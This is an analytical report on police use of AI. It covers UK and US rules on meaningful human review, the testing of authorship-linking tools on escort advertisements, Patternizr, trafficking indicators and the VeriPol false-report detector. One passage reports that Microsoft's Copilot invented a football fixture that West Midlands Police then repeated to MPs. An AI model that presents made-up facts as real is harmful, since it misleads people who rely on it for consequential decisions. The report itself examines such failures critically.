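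The law leaves others to define "meaningful" human involvement. The fullest attempt so far is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance published in March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. It covers general data protection law rather than policing, but the wording it interprets is the same. Under the guidance, a reviewer should be able to change the outcome, have the authority to do so, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. Every decision has to be reviewed in this way before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks don't count, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Having designed the system doesn't count either. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

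By this standard, ten seconds could be enough if the analyst had already spent an hour on the same phone number and recognised it in a new advertisement. If her screen showed only a score and a button, she didn't consider the relevant data. To show that the review was meaningful, the force would need a record of what she opened, her reasons for approving the flag and examples of flags she had rejected. A sergeant who read the advertisement, checked earlier reports about the address and then chose to send a patrol would have supplied the judgement that the analyst didn't, but officers who went because the address was on their task list would not have.

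The draft also counts any conclusion that may influence what an organisation does as a decision, provided the system has evaluated personal information and not simply applied a rule that a person set in advance. If a triage system ranks a woman's report of threats so low that nobody reads it, the effect on her could be serious, and no human will have been involved. Her case therefore fits the definition of an automated decision better than the flagged advertisement does.

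The regulator's existing page for police, ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, predates the new law and is under review. It rules out "a token review" and says the reviewer should consider all the available input and output data. The updates planned in ICO's *Law enforcement* cover data transfers and people's requests to see their data, but not automated decisions. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions should eventually fill this gap, since the regulations requiring it refer to the police provisions as well as the general ones. In *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the code to take effect in 2027, after which courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

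### The police chiefs' covenant and PoliceAI

British police have also made their own promises. Every member of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) endorsed the principles in its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* on 28 September 2023. One principle is that AI should support human judgement, not replace it. Anyone who develops or uses AI in policing must give the principles "due regard", which is weaker than a duty to follow them.

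The covenant has since become part of professional guidance. The College of Policing's *Data ethics principles* (2025) applies wherever a decision might affect individuals or communities, and states that the technology "does not make the final decision". A companion page, the College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025), adds that the person deciding should be aware of the AI's risks and limitations. It also suggests that forces with little experience of AI start with well-established uses such as searching case files and producing simple summaries. This advice is questionable because it is hard to spot what a search or summary has missed.

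The analyst's click satisfies the covenant on a literal reading, since a human made the final decision. Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, warns that the principle can backfire if officers treat AI recommendations as objective truth. West Midlands Police provided an example when it moved to keep fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in Birmingham. Its case included an earlier fixture against West Ham that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had invented. Senior officers repeated false information from Copilot in planning meetings and to MPs. People made every decision in that case, so a rule against solely automated decisions would not have prevented those decisions.

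Individual forces can set firmer rules. Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (2026) requires human challenge in all use of AI. It also requires staff to understand how the algorithm works and to have enough training to spot its errors. One of the eight principles in the NPCC's national AI strategy, listed in techUK's *Demystifying the adoption of AI in police forces across England & Wales* (2025), makes a single trained individual accountable for each tool's operation and outputs. The woman in the example would then have someone to hold responsible, though that person may never have seen her advertisement.

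techUK, a trade body for technology companies, considers the overall governance strong. The civil liberties group Liberty disagrees. Liberty's *Predictive policing* argues that voluntary oversight is failing and that police are "marking their own homework".

The national centre PoliceAI is meant to put some of these promises into practice. The College of Policing hosts it, and it grew out of the NPCC's AI team. According to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), it has about 50 staff and is working on a tool that prepares and checks case files, with trials in 2026 and a national rollout in 2027. In the announcement, the NPCC promises that safeguards will keep human judgement central but does not describe them.

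The Home Office's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that PoliceAI will test and compare tools and help forces adopt them, but will not judge whether using a tool is ethical or make operational decisions based on the tool's output. Chief officers remain responsible for both. If the force in the example bought its tool on PoliceAI's advice, its chief would still have to make sure analysts had time to read the advertisements.

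PoliceAI also has to speed up adoption while testing whether the tools are good enough. Those aims can conflict, so outside scrutiny would help. In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government promised independent testing for accuracy and bias, and a first version of a public register of police AI tools by autumn 2026. The Home Office wants the register to cover each tool's purpose, its risks and how the force reduces them. The register can show that a force relies on human review, but somebody would have to look at individual cases to find out whether the review works.

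### Federal rules in the United States

The main federal rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil liberties, privacy or safety. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, though it might be able to if the rules covered only solely automated decisions.

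For each high-impact use, an agency must test the tool before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people affected by a decision a way to challenge it. Agencies had a year to comply and were supposed to stop using tools that did not meet these requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example when it would seriously obstruct critical operations.

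If federal agents ran the tool in the example, the flag would very likely count as a principal basis for the visit, because the analyst added almost nothing to it. The agency would then have to show what its testing found and how its oversight suited the risk. The memorandum sets no minimum length for an individual review, so the ten-second review would be evidence of poor oversight but would not break a specific rule.

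M-25-21 does not bind state and local police, who do most American policing. For a city department, the main federal limit on the visit is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. Officers may generally walk up to a front door and knock, as any visitor could, whatever prompted them to go. They would normally need a warrant to enter without consent, and a judge would review the grounds for it. No general federal law requires anyone to read the advertisement before the visit. Some states have begun to regulate narrower uses of AI, such as drafting police reports.

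### Whether the rules excuse weak review

Critics of human oversight rules, including the policy scholar Ben Green, argue that such rules can make a bad tool look acceptable. British law shows how this could happen. If the analyst's click counts as meaningful involvement, the force owes the woman none of the four safeguards for automated decisions, and paying someone to click is cheaper than providing them. These rules would then give her no right to learn that software picked out her advertisement or to ask for a human review.

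Lawmakers anticipated part of this objection, which is why the British test requires involvement to be meaningful and the AI Act requires reviewers to have competence, authority and support. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it held that a credit score can itself be the decision, even if a person takes the final step. On this view, a force that relies on a rubber stamp is breaking the law rather than exploiting a gap in it. However, British ministers can make regulations specifying what does and does not count as meaningful, so a future government could approve quite a limited form of review if Parliament agreed.

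The lawmakers' answer works only if someone identifies reviews that merely approve the software's output. Arnold & Porter describe discouraging ICO research on recruitment, which found that many employers using automated hiring tools were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that several didn't realise or acknowledge it. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) likewise cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Unlike job applicants, who at least know they were turned down, the woman in the example doesn't know why the police came, and a force that believes its reviews are meaningful has no reason under these rules to tell her.

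The ICO's older guidance for police describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. That may be true, but nobody can know without examining how reviews are done, and a force could start with its own logs. In the first section's example, only 40 of the 135 flagged reports were true cases. An analyst who approved 130 of them would have let through at least 90 false alarms, and the force would struggle to call her involvement meaningful.

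## Testing a tool that links texts to one author or offender

An analyst who has to accept or reject a proposed link needs to know how often the tool gets links wrong. The analyst can rarely learn this from a developer's headline score, because test collections tend to be small and to contain the right author, while police search much larger collections, often for someone who isn't in them.

Saxena's (2026) doctoral thesis at Maastricht University, *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, illustrates the difference. Saxena trained software to link escort advertisements by their writing style and photographs so that investigators could trace possible trafficking networks.

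### From texts to a network

The software first turns each text into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. During training, developers give a language model many texts whose authors they know and adjust it until texts by the same author get similar vectors and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. Spelling, punctuation and favourite phrases affect the numbers, but so does the subject of the text.

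The software then scores how similar two vectors are, usually with a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, and |a| is the length of vector a. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

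Next, someone sets a threshold, and the software links every pair of texts that reaches it. Saxena uses 0.50 in some sample graphs, only for demonstration. To learn what such a score means, testers have to count how many pairs of texts by different authors score at least that high, because the score isn't a probability.

The links then form a network. If the tool links advertisement A to B and B to C, an analyst may treat all three as the work of one person or group, even if A and C look nothing alike.

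### Phone numbers in place of authors

Saxena's advertisements came from Backpage, an American classified-advertising website that the authorities later shut down. Nobody knows who wrote them, so Saxena used phone numbers as the ground truth, treating all advertisements with the same number as the work of one advertiser. Advertisers often disguised their numbers, for example by writing "threeoh2FOUR", so a separate program had to recover the digits. It read 98.9% of a test set perfectly. Saxena then masked the digits so that the linking model couldn't use them.

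The IDTraffickers dataset contains 87,595 text advertisements from 41 cities, grouped by phone number under 5,244 advertisers. A second dataset, MATCHED, contains 27,619 texts and 55,115 photographs from seven cities.

A phone number is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for an author's name. Someone with two phones may count as two authors, and two women who share a phone count as one. An advertisement that lists two numbers groups together everything posted under either. Saxena, Ashpole and colleagues (2023), who introduced the first dataset in *IDTraffickers*, also note that several advertisers often shared one account.

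These labels make some of the model's errors hard to interpret. In one case the model assigned an advertisement to the wrong advertiser, according to the labels, but both advertisers used long rows of question marks and mentioned Japanese services. Saxena could not tell whether they were two unrelated advertisers or one business with two phones.

The labels also limit which advertisements the test covers. Saxena started with 513,705 advertisements but kept only the 202,439 (39%) that had a phone number the software could extract. Police can already use an ordinary search to link advertisements that share a number, so they most need a style tool for the advertisements that the test left out. People who hide their number completely may also write differently from people who don't.

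### Known advertisers and new ones

In a closed-set test, every text comes from someone on a fixed list, and the model has to pick the right name. Saxena measured success with macro-F1, which starts from the model's precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) for each advertiser. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all advertisers, so someone with five advertisements counts as much as someone with 500.

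The best model that combined text and images reached a macro-F1 of 0.98 on advertisements from the South, the region that supplied the training data. The best text model reached 0.65 and the best image model 0.64. Some of the gain may be real, since photographs and wording can carry different clues. But Saxena repeated each text once for every photograph attached to it, so an advertisement with five photographs became five examples. The thesis doesn't describe keeping all five together in either the training data or the test data. If they were split between the two, the model could have scored well by recognising texts it had already seen.

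A closed-set model also has to name somebody. If the true author isn't on the list, every possible answer is wrong.

An open-set test can include authors the model has never seen. Saxena gave the trained model advertisements from the Midwest, West and Northeast, and for each one the software ranked others from the same region by similarity. Saxena measured the rankings by R-Precision, which is the share of the top R results that are true matches, where R is the number of true matches in the collection. For an advertisement with 20 matches, finding 15 of them in the top 20 gives 0.75.

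The combined model averaged 0.74 across the three regions when it used only the text. It scored 0.15 with images alone and 0.72 with both. Training on photographs did improve the text-only score, since a model trained on text alone had averaged 0.68. But including photographs in the search did not improve the results, even though they had helped produce the score of 0.98 in the closed-set test.

The model's R-Precision score on text fell from 0.92 in the South to 0.74 elsewhere. This is a fairer estimate of how much worse it did on less familiar material than comparing 0.98 with 0.74, because those two figures come from measures that count different things.

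Many advertisers in the new regions had also posted in the South, so Saxena separately scored those who appeared only in the new region. In the Midwest, the model did better on these advertisers than on those who had also posted in the South. It did about equally well on both groups in the West and worse on the new advertisers in the Northeast, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the result. A bigger concern is that all the advertisements came from one website and included many near-copies, which Saxena found difficult to remove and which an ordinary text search can also find.

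The advertisements are also about ten years old. Most of the thesis dates them from December 2015 to April 2016, but its conclusion gives April 2015 to December 2016. The 2023 paper also gives the shorter period, so the conclusion probably swapped the years.

Saxena speculates that advertisers may since then have started writing with language models. If so, the tool could wrongly link two strangers who use the same chatbot, or fail to link advertisements by one person who asks it for ten different styles. Before relying on such a tool, a force should test it on recent advertisements from the sites the force searches, using closed investigations that established who wrote them.

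### False links in a large collection

R-Precision is also limited as a guide to police work because the tester knows how many true matches each query has and looks at exactly that many results. A detective doesn't know whether there are 20 matches or none, so they normally rely on a threshold.

Suppose an analyst searches for matches to one advertisement in a collection that contains 20 true matches and 100,000 unrelated advertisements. Even if the tool wrongly matches only 0.1% of the unrelated advertisements, it returns 100 false links. If it also finds 15 of the 20 true matches, the analyst gets 115 results, of which 15 are right, a precision of 13%.

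The same tool looks far better in a small collection:

| Unrelated advertisements searched | False links | True links found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 15 of 20 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 15 of 20 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 15 of 20 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 15 of 20 | 1.5% |

Saxena's three new regions had between about 2,600 and 8,600 advertisements each, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the tool would search a whole national website. If the author posted nothing else, the analyst in the example still gets about 100 results, all of them false. A realistic test has to include queries that have no correct match.

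Comparing every advertisement with every other produces many more false links. A collection of 100,000 advertisements has almost five billion pairs, so a false-match rate of 0.1% would produce about five million false links.

A higher threshold reduces false matches but can also exclude true ones. If it cut the false-match rate to 0.01% but the tool then found only 12 of the 20 true matches, there would be 10 false links and precision would rise to 55%. The analyst could also search only one city and month, which leaves fewer unrelated advertisements to match by accident. But that would miss someone whom a trafficker moves between cities, and tracing such movements is one of the main reasons for using the tool.

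False links do more damage once they enter a network. Suppose one author wrote a group of 30 advertisements and someone else wrote a group of 40. A single false link between the groups creates an apparent network of 70 and implies 1,200 false associations, because each of the 30 now appears connected to each of the 40. If the second group belongs to a violent trafficker, a woman in the first group who works alone may look like an accomplice or a victim.

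Forces can reduce the risk of wrongly merging two groups by requiring a second, independent connection, such as a shared payment account, before they merge them. The network display should also distinguish links based on style from links based on a phone number, and keep the two original texts behind each link. Otherwise an analyst who later finds a mistaken link may not be able to tell which conclusions depended on it.

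### What a correct link shows

Even a correct link shows only that two texts probably have the same author, not that anyone is being trafficked. Saxena, Ashpole and colleagues say they do not claim that all the advertisements in IDTraffickers involve sex trafficking.

Suppose advertisements for three women in different cities share the same unusual phrasing. A trafficker may have written all three. But the women might use the same agency, or one of them might write advertisements for her friends. The texts may not even share an author, because people copy advertisements that seem to attract clients and fill in templates that others have written, two practices that Saxena lists among the likely causes of false links.

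An analyst can test some of these explanations before anyone visits the women. Searching the whole site for the phrase will show whether dozens of other people use it, and the posting dates may show who copied whom. These checks work better than relying on the words the software highlights to explain a link, because Saxena found such highlighting inconsistent. Investigators still need to make inquiries beyond the text to establish exploitation, even when the wording contains supposed indicators of trafficking.

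Saxena intends these links to guide investigations and advises police not to rely on them alone as evidence for a prosecution. A false link can still lead officers to the wrong person, so it matters whether some people are more likely than others to be falsely linked.

### Who receives the false links

In *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025) measured how unevenly false matches are distributed among individuals. They tested five models on blogs, Reddit comments and fan fiction. In each test, a model ranked a large pool of candidates by how similar their writing was to texts by one author.

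If the ranking were random, every candidate would appear in the top ten about equally often. With 9,000 bloggers and 2,500 searches, each would appear about 2.8 times, which the researchers round up to three. Their Misattribution Unfairness Index adds up all the appearances above the expected number:

MAUI = Σ max(0, c − E) ÷ [k × (N − E)]

For each candidate, c is the actual number of appearances in the top k and E is the expected number. N is the number of searches. The denominator is the largest total possible, so an index of 1 means that the same k people appear in the top k in every search. An index of 0 means that nobody appears more often than expected.

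All five models were uneven in how often they placed different people in the top ten. In the worst case, a general-purpose model called SBERT placed one Reddit user there 117 times instead of the expected three. If those had been police searches, that person would have come under suspicion repeatedly because of how the model represented their writing.

Accuracy was a poor guide to fairness. On the blogs, the most accurate model put the true author in the top eight 97% of the time and had an unfairness index of 0.26 for the top ten. A model called Style Embedding put the true author in the top eight only 45% of the time but had the lowest index, 0.14. SBERT did so 61% of the time and was less fair than either, with an index of 0.36. Saxena also tried Style Embedding on the escort advertisements but chose a more accurate model. That may well have been the right choice, but accuracy scores alone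 can't show how it affected the spread of false links.

People whose vectors lay close to the average of everyone's were most at risk of being wrongly matched. They ranked higher than others for texts they hadn't written, and their own texts tended to be harder to trace to them. This is probably because their writing is less distinctive. On an escort site, this could include anyone who writes a short, conventional advertisement. A police force could check for the problem by running several hundred searches with known answers and counting how often each advertiser wrongly ranks near the top. Analysts could then be more cautious about matches with the advertisers who often do.

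Someone who shares a regional dialect with the writer is a more plausible candidate, so one could object that equal risk is the wrong standard. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues accept that a shared dialect is useful for finding authors, but they argue that a whole demographic group shouldn't come under extra scrutiny when one member is a suspect.

In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) show how that could happen. They collected English comments by Reddit users who had stated their gender, native language or year of birth. They trained a model on about 5,000 words from each person and asked it to choose the author of a new comment from 4, 8 or 16 candidates.

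The model showed no sign of bias when the true author was among the candidates. It was about equally accurate for men and women, for native and non-native English speakers, and for people born around 1970 and around 2000. The mix of candidates made no difference either.

Wyss and Overdorf then removed the true author from the candidates, so the model had to attribute each comment to someone else. It tended to choose someone from the same group as the real writer. The model was more likely to attribute a woman's comment to another woman, and the same pattern appeared for age with 16 candidates. For non-native speakers, the tendency was stronger when they all had the same first language.

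This matters for escort advertisements, because the real author will often be missing from the collection. If a trafficker who isn't in the police's files writes English with habits carried over from Spanish, the tool may point to another Spanish speaker who is in them. Investigators might find the match more convincing because that person fits the profile. A closed-set fairness test would not reveal this problem.

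The size of the effect in police work is uncertain. The study used at most 16 candidates, and its users wrote long comments over a year or two, mostly in fluent English. Escort advertisements are shorter and messier. Saxena's thesis includes an ethics questionnaire that covers discrimination, but its datasets have no labels for age or ethnicity, so they can't be used to settle the question. A force could repeat the experiment on its own data by removing known authors from the collection and recording whom the tool names instead.

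### Patternizr

Police have used a related kind of tool, Patternizr, in routine work. The New York City Police Department introduced it in December 2016 to look for crimes that the same offender may have committed. *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns*, published in 2019 by the tool's developers, Chohlas-Wood and Levine, evaluates it. The department first disclosed the tool at that time, according to Security Sales & Integration's *NYPD Reveals It Has Been Using an Algorithm to Help Spot Crime*.

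An analyst starts with one crime report, and Patternizr compares it with the others on file. It uses the wording of the reports together with facts such as the time, location, weapon and suspect's height. Separate models handle burglary, robbery and grand larceny, which is theft above a set value. The developers trained them on about ten years of patterns that investigators had put together by hand.

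Most unrelated crimes happen far apart, so a model could look accurate in training by using only distance and date. The developers therefore added extra pairs of unrelated crimes that had happened close together, so that the models had to learn other differences. Someone testing a tool for linking escort advertisements could similarly include unrelated advertisements from the same city that offer similar services.

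Patternizr shows the most similar crimes ten at a time and has no threshold for making a link. The analyst can filter the crimes and read any two reports side by side. Specialist units must approve a pattern before it becomes official.

For each crime type, the developers took 150 known patterns that the models hadn't seen, picked one crime from each and checked where the rest appeared in the ranking. They counted a pattern as fully rebuilt if all its other crimes ranked above every unrelated one.

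| Crime type | Patterns fully rebuilt | Patterns with at least one match in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 37% | 82% |
| Robbery | 26% | 78% |
| Grand larceny | 27% | 76% |

These are good results for a search through hundreds of thousands of reports. Patternizr also typically did better than a simple method in which an investigator reads reports from the same precinct, starting with those closest in time. That comparison left out patterns that crossed precinct boundaries, which the simple method could not have found.

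But every crime in this test belonged to a known pattern. In the training records, only about 30,000 of the 200,000 to 400,000 reports for each crime type did, or about 8% to 15%. An analyst who runs an ordinary report through Patternizr will therefore often have no known match to find, but the screen will still show ten candidates. The test didn't measure how often analysts build a false pattern from them. The developers suspect that their figures understate the tool's performance, because investigators probably missed some real matches in the old records. But the patterns investigators did find may also have been easier to detect, which would make the figures overstate performance.

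To prevent racial bias, the developers left out suspects' race and gender, and recorded the general area of a crime only in squares more than nine miles wide, so that the models couldn't use neighbourhood as a substitute for race. They then drew 5 to 10 million pairs of crimes of each type and looked at those that scored above 0.5. No racial group appeared among the suspects in these pairs more often than in random pairs.

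This is useful evidence that Patternizr didn't recommend one group's crimes more often overall, but it doesn't show whether the recommendations were equally accurate for each group. Two groups could appear equally often while one received most of the false matches. Wyss and Overdorf found this kind of difference only after removing the true author. To check for it, the developers would have had to compare the share of wrong recommendations by race.

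In the first half of 2018, police ran about 400 reports a week through Patternizr, roughly 30% of the burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies recorded. One analyst was looking at a robbery in which a shoplifter stealing power drills had attacked an employee with a hypodermic needle. The software found a robbery in a distant precinct that also involved a drill and a needle. Detectives arrested a man who later pleaded guilty to larceny and assault.

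Analysts were creating more than 90 preliminary patterns a week with Patternizr. Chohlas-Wood and Levine take that number as a sign of the tool's value, but the specialist units had not yet reviewed those patterns. The share the units later rejected would have been a better measure of how often Patternizr and its users were wrong.

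## Testing a tool that predicts a crime from text

A predictive tool might look for signs of trafficking in an escort advertisement or signs of lying in a robbery report. To test it, someone has to use evidence other than the text to establish whether there was trafficking or the report was false.

### Ground truth for a hidden crime

American federal law defines sex trafficking as recruiting, transporting or obtaining someone for a commercial sex act through force, fraud or coercion, or when the person is under 18. An advertisement rarely shows any of this, so investigators need the person's own account, messages, hotel receipts or proof of age.

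Researchers have often settled for testing software against experts' labels, which are easier to get. Giommoni, a criminologist at Cardiff University, describes earlier work in which trafficking experts labelled advertisements as "of interest" or "not of interest". Testing against these labels measures how well the software reproduces the experts' judgements. If the experts wrongly believe that "new in town" is a sign of trafficking, software that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Experts also don't always agree on the labels.

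Shared phone numbers, which Saxena used in place of authors' names, are no better for this purpose. They can suggest that one person posted 20 advertisements, but an independent escort may well post that many too.

Court outcomes are stronger evidence but imperfect. In one Texas case, a man took all the money a woman earned from selling sex and became violent towards her. Police arrested him for trafficking, but he pleaded guilty to aggravated promotion of prostitution. A researcher who relied on convictions would have counted her advertisements as non-trafficking.

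### The escort advertisement study

That case comes from *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich, 2022), a study funded by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. Lugo-Graulich's team analysed 1,586 advertisements from 318 closed cases in seven states. They read the files in 114 of the cases and decided whether the facts met the federal definition, whatever the final charge. If a file contained too little evidence, they marked the outcome as unknown. For the other 204 cases, they relied on outcomes that another researcher had confirmed with the authorities. The 114 cases supplied 1,330 of the advertisements, so the team had checked the facts behind most of the texts but only about a third of the cases.

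The researchers tested 27 possible indicators of trafficking, drawn from earlier research, police practice and focus groups that included survivors and sex workers. Many had never been tested this way. Police Chief Magazine's *Debunking Conventional Wisdom* explains that some came from organizations such as the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, and that later studies cited them as definitive without checking how often they appeared in non-trafficking cases.

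The main analysis used logistic regression on advertisements for services other than massage. This method estimates how strongly each feature is associated with an outcome when the other features stay the same. The table lists the six clearest results.

| Feature of the advertisement | Share of trafficking ads | Share of non-trafficking ads | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
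| Disguised phone number | 20.4% | 3.7% | 12.7 | 2 to 79 |
| Ethnicity of the person advertised | 33.3% | 11.1% | 6.5 | 1.7 to 25 |
| Language suggesting youth | 42.6% | 34.3% | 5.8 | 1.7 to 20 |
| Assurances of trustworthiness, such as "100% real" | 25.9% | 18.5% | 5.7 | 1.3 to 26 |
| Language about travel, such as "new in town" | 34.3% | 61.1% | 0.29 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Available 24 hours a day | 10.9% | 15.7% | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.4 |

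The original results table doesn't label its figures as odds ratios, but the accompanying text treats them that way. The standard errors also produce the stated significance levels if the figures are odds ratios. The ranges above are calculated from those standard errors.

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. An advertisement with a 50% chance of involving trafficking has odds of 1, and multiplying those odds by 12.7 raises the chance to about 93%. If the chance is already 90%, the odds are 9, and the same multiplication raises the chance only to 99%. The study's summary is therefore misleading when it says a disguised number made trafficking almost 12 times as likely. It also says advertisements offering 24-hour availability were "10% less likely" to represent trafficking, although the odds were about 92% lower.

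Most of the other familiar signs did not reliably predict trafficking, including a stated age under 23, several people in one advertisement, prices, rules for screening clients and restrictions on clients' ethnicity. Emojis did not help predict it either. Language about meeting at the escort's place or the client's seemed to predict it at first, but the result was not consistent when the team varied the analysis.

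Stated age probably failed to predict trafficking because advertisements in both groups misstate it. Trafficking victims were on average 2.7 years younger than their advertisements claimed, while the other women were nearly a year older than theirs. Investigators told the team that they first look for whether the person in the photograph appears young. Photographs of young-looking people appeared in 26% of non-trafficking advertisements and only 9% of trafficking ones, though the 26% was only five of 19 advertisements.

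The indicators also worked differently in massage advertisements, where neither disguised numbers nor ethnicity was significantly associated with trafficking. A force can't assume that a tool it has tested on one part of the sex trade will work on another.

### Weaknesses in the sample

The study's great advantage is that it included advertisements from cases where the team had found no trafficking. But the main dataset had only 108 of these, and about four of them had a disguised phone number, the strongest indicator. A few more such numbers among them would have made the indicator look much weaker, so its estimated strength ranges widely, from 2 to 79. The regression used 853 advertisements, but they came from only 75 cases, and advertisements from the same case tend to resemble one another.

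With 27 indicators tested, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance, even if none were connected with trafficking. A strict correction for the number of tests would require a p-value below about 0.002, and none of the four indicators that predicted trafficking meets that threshold. They are promising candidates for a second test on new cases.

Lugo-Graulich acknowledges that police had used some of the indicators to choose which advertisements to investigate. She advises particular caution about youthful language, both for this reason and because independent sex workers use it in their marketing. The non-trafficking advertisements also came from cases that police had opened, often for prostitution, so they may differ from advertisements by women whom police never investigated.

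Some labels were also too broad. The team labelled whole cases, and the Texas case involved one victim and two women whom police did not consider trafficked. Nobody could tell which of the 46 advertisements belonged to whom. The victim had also worked independently for about nine months between two periods with the man. Labelling all 46 as trafficking would teach a model that some advertisements for independent work are trafficking.

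The combined results can also hide a failure to find children. Disguised phone numbers appeared in 24% of advertisements for adults but only 11% of those for minors. A tool that relied heavily on this indicator could find many adult victims and still miss most of the children, so a force should measure sensitivity separately for adults and children.

### From police files to a whole website

In the main dataset, 90% of the advertisements with known outcomes involved trafficking. Police had already selected these cases, so the rate on an ordinary escort site is probably much lower. That rate is unknown, and the 2% in the next table is an assumption. Both columns show the expected results of searching 10,000 advertisements with a tool that has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

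| | Police files, 90% trafficking | Website, assumed 2% trafficking |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficking advertisements | 9,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 7,200 | 160 |
| Other advertisements | 1,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 980 |
| Precision | 99% | 14% |

The tool distinguishes the two kinds of advertisement equally well in both columns. It looks almost infallible in the police files, but even a program that flagged everything would be right 90% of the time there. On the website, it wrongly flags about six advertisements for each one it flags correctly. If the true rate were 10%, 47% of its flags would be correct.

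The study's figures for disguised phone numbers show the same problem. If a tool flagged every advertisement with a disguised number, about 98% of its flags would be correct in the study's known cases. On a site where 2% of advertisements involved trafficking, only about 10% would be correct, even if disguised numbers were as common among trafficking advertisements, and among other advertisements, as in the study. The tool would also miss four in five trafficking advertisements.

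If 2% of advertisements involve trafficking, a tool with 80% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 98.4% for half the advertisements it flags to be trafficking cases. Confirming a specificity that high takes many non-trafficking examples. A tool that raised no false alarms on 108 non-trafficking advertisements could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%, in which case only 37% of the advertisements it flagged would involve trafficking. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.5% would take about 600 non-trafficking advertisements with no false alarms. A vendor that has tested its tool on thousands of trafficking advertisements and a few dozen others can't provide this evidence.

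### Whether advertisements can identify trafficking at all

In an earlier study of British advertisements, Giommoni proposed using indicators of trafficking as a quick screen before applying more thorough methods. Treating a single indicator as suspicious would have flagged 81% of the advertisements. Requiring three would have flagged a manageable 1.7%, but counting indicators doesn't show whether those advertisements involved trafficking. In 2024 Giommoni went further, arguing that advertisements alone can never identify trafficking.

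The American study answers some objections to using advertisements. The researchers tested their indicators against non-trafficking cases, and for most of the texts they took the labels from case files instead of an expert's impression of the advertisement. They also consulted sex workers, who gave innocent explanations for signs that police found suspicious. An independent worker may screen clients, for instance, to stay safe.

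The text also can't show who is under threat. In a case that ran from New York to Georgia, two trafficked girls posted their own advertisements and said the photographs weren't of them. The 288 advertisements used at least 50 names, but police identified only two victims. A reader could not have worked out from the advertisements how many people were involved, let alone who was forcing them.

Each indicator can also apply to innocent people. A woman may disguise her phone number to keep it out of databases, or mention her ethnicity because clients ask. The indicators may also become outdated. Most of the advertisements predate the closure of Backpage in 2018, and traffickers who learn that police look for disguised numbers can stop disguising theirs.

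This is consistent with the study's own advice. The Justice Research and Statistics Association's *A Guidebook for Law Enforcement and Prosecutors*, which presents the study's results, states that advertisements alone cannot be used to determine whether trafficking is present. A National Institute of Justice summary recommends using them to generate leads and support investigations.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a weak lead is worth following. A precision of 14% could justify checking a phone number against existing trafficking cases, which takes a minute and disturbs nobody. But it would be a poor reason to send officers to seven addresses, because on average six of the visits would be to people who weren't being trafficked.

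### How VeriPol learned to recognise a lie

Investigators seem to have a better chance of finding out the truth about robbery reports, since they may discover the supposedly stolen phone in the complainant's home. Spain's National Police used a tool called VeriPol to estimate the probability that a robbery report was false. Three university researchers and a police officer with a doctorate in mathematics developed the tool and described it in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018).

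The developers trained the tool on 1,122 reports from 2015. One experienced officer spent two years reviewing and classifying them, labelling 534 true and 588 false. The developers discarded many reports whose classification was uncertain, so the test left out the kind of case in which police would most want help.

The software counted words and grammatical features, then used logistic regression to give each a weight. "Lawyer", "insurance" and "iPhone" made it more likely to classify a report as false, as did "helmet" and "back", which often appeared when complainants had not seen their attacker's face. "Bus", "doctor" and "neighbour" made it more likely to classify a report as true. True reports were generally longer and described the attack and attacker in more detail. The developers sensibly removed the names of provinces and regions, because police in some areas were better at detecting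 false reports or gave them higher priority. The records therefore partly reflected police effort.

The reports that VeriPol analysed were in officers' words, not the complainants'. In AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, an officer says that police never make a strict transcription and write down what they have understood. VeriPol training also taught officers to write in a way the software could process. The software treated a high proportion of the word "disregard" as a sign of a false report, but the word came from a standard legal warning in every report. The warning makes up more of a short report, so by counting this word the software was measuring length. If an officer doubted a complainant and wrote less, VeriPol could have given the report a high score because of the officer's own doubt.

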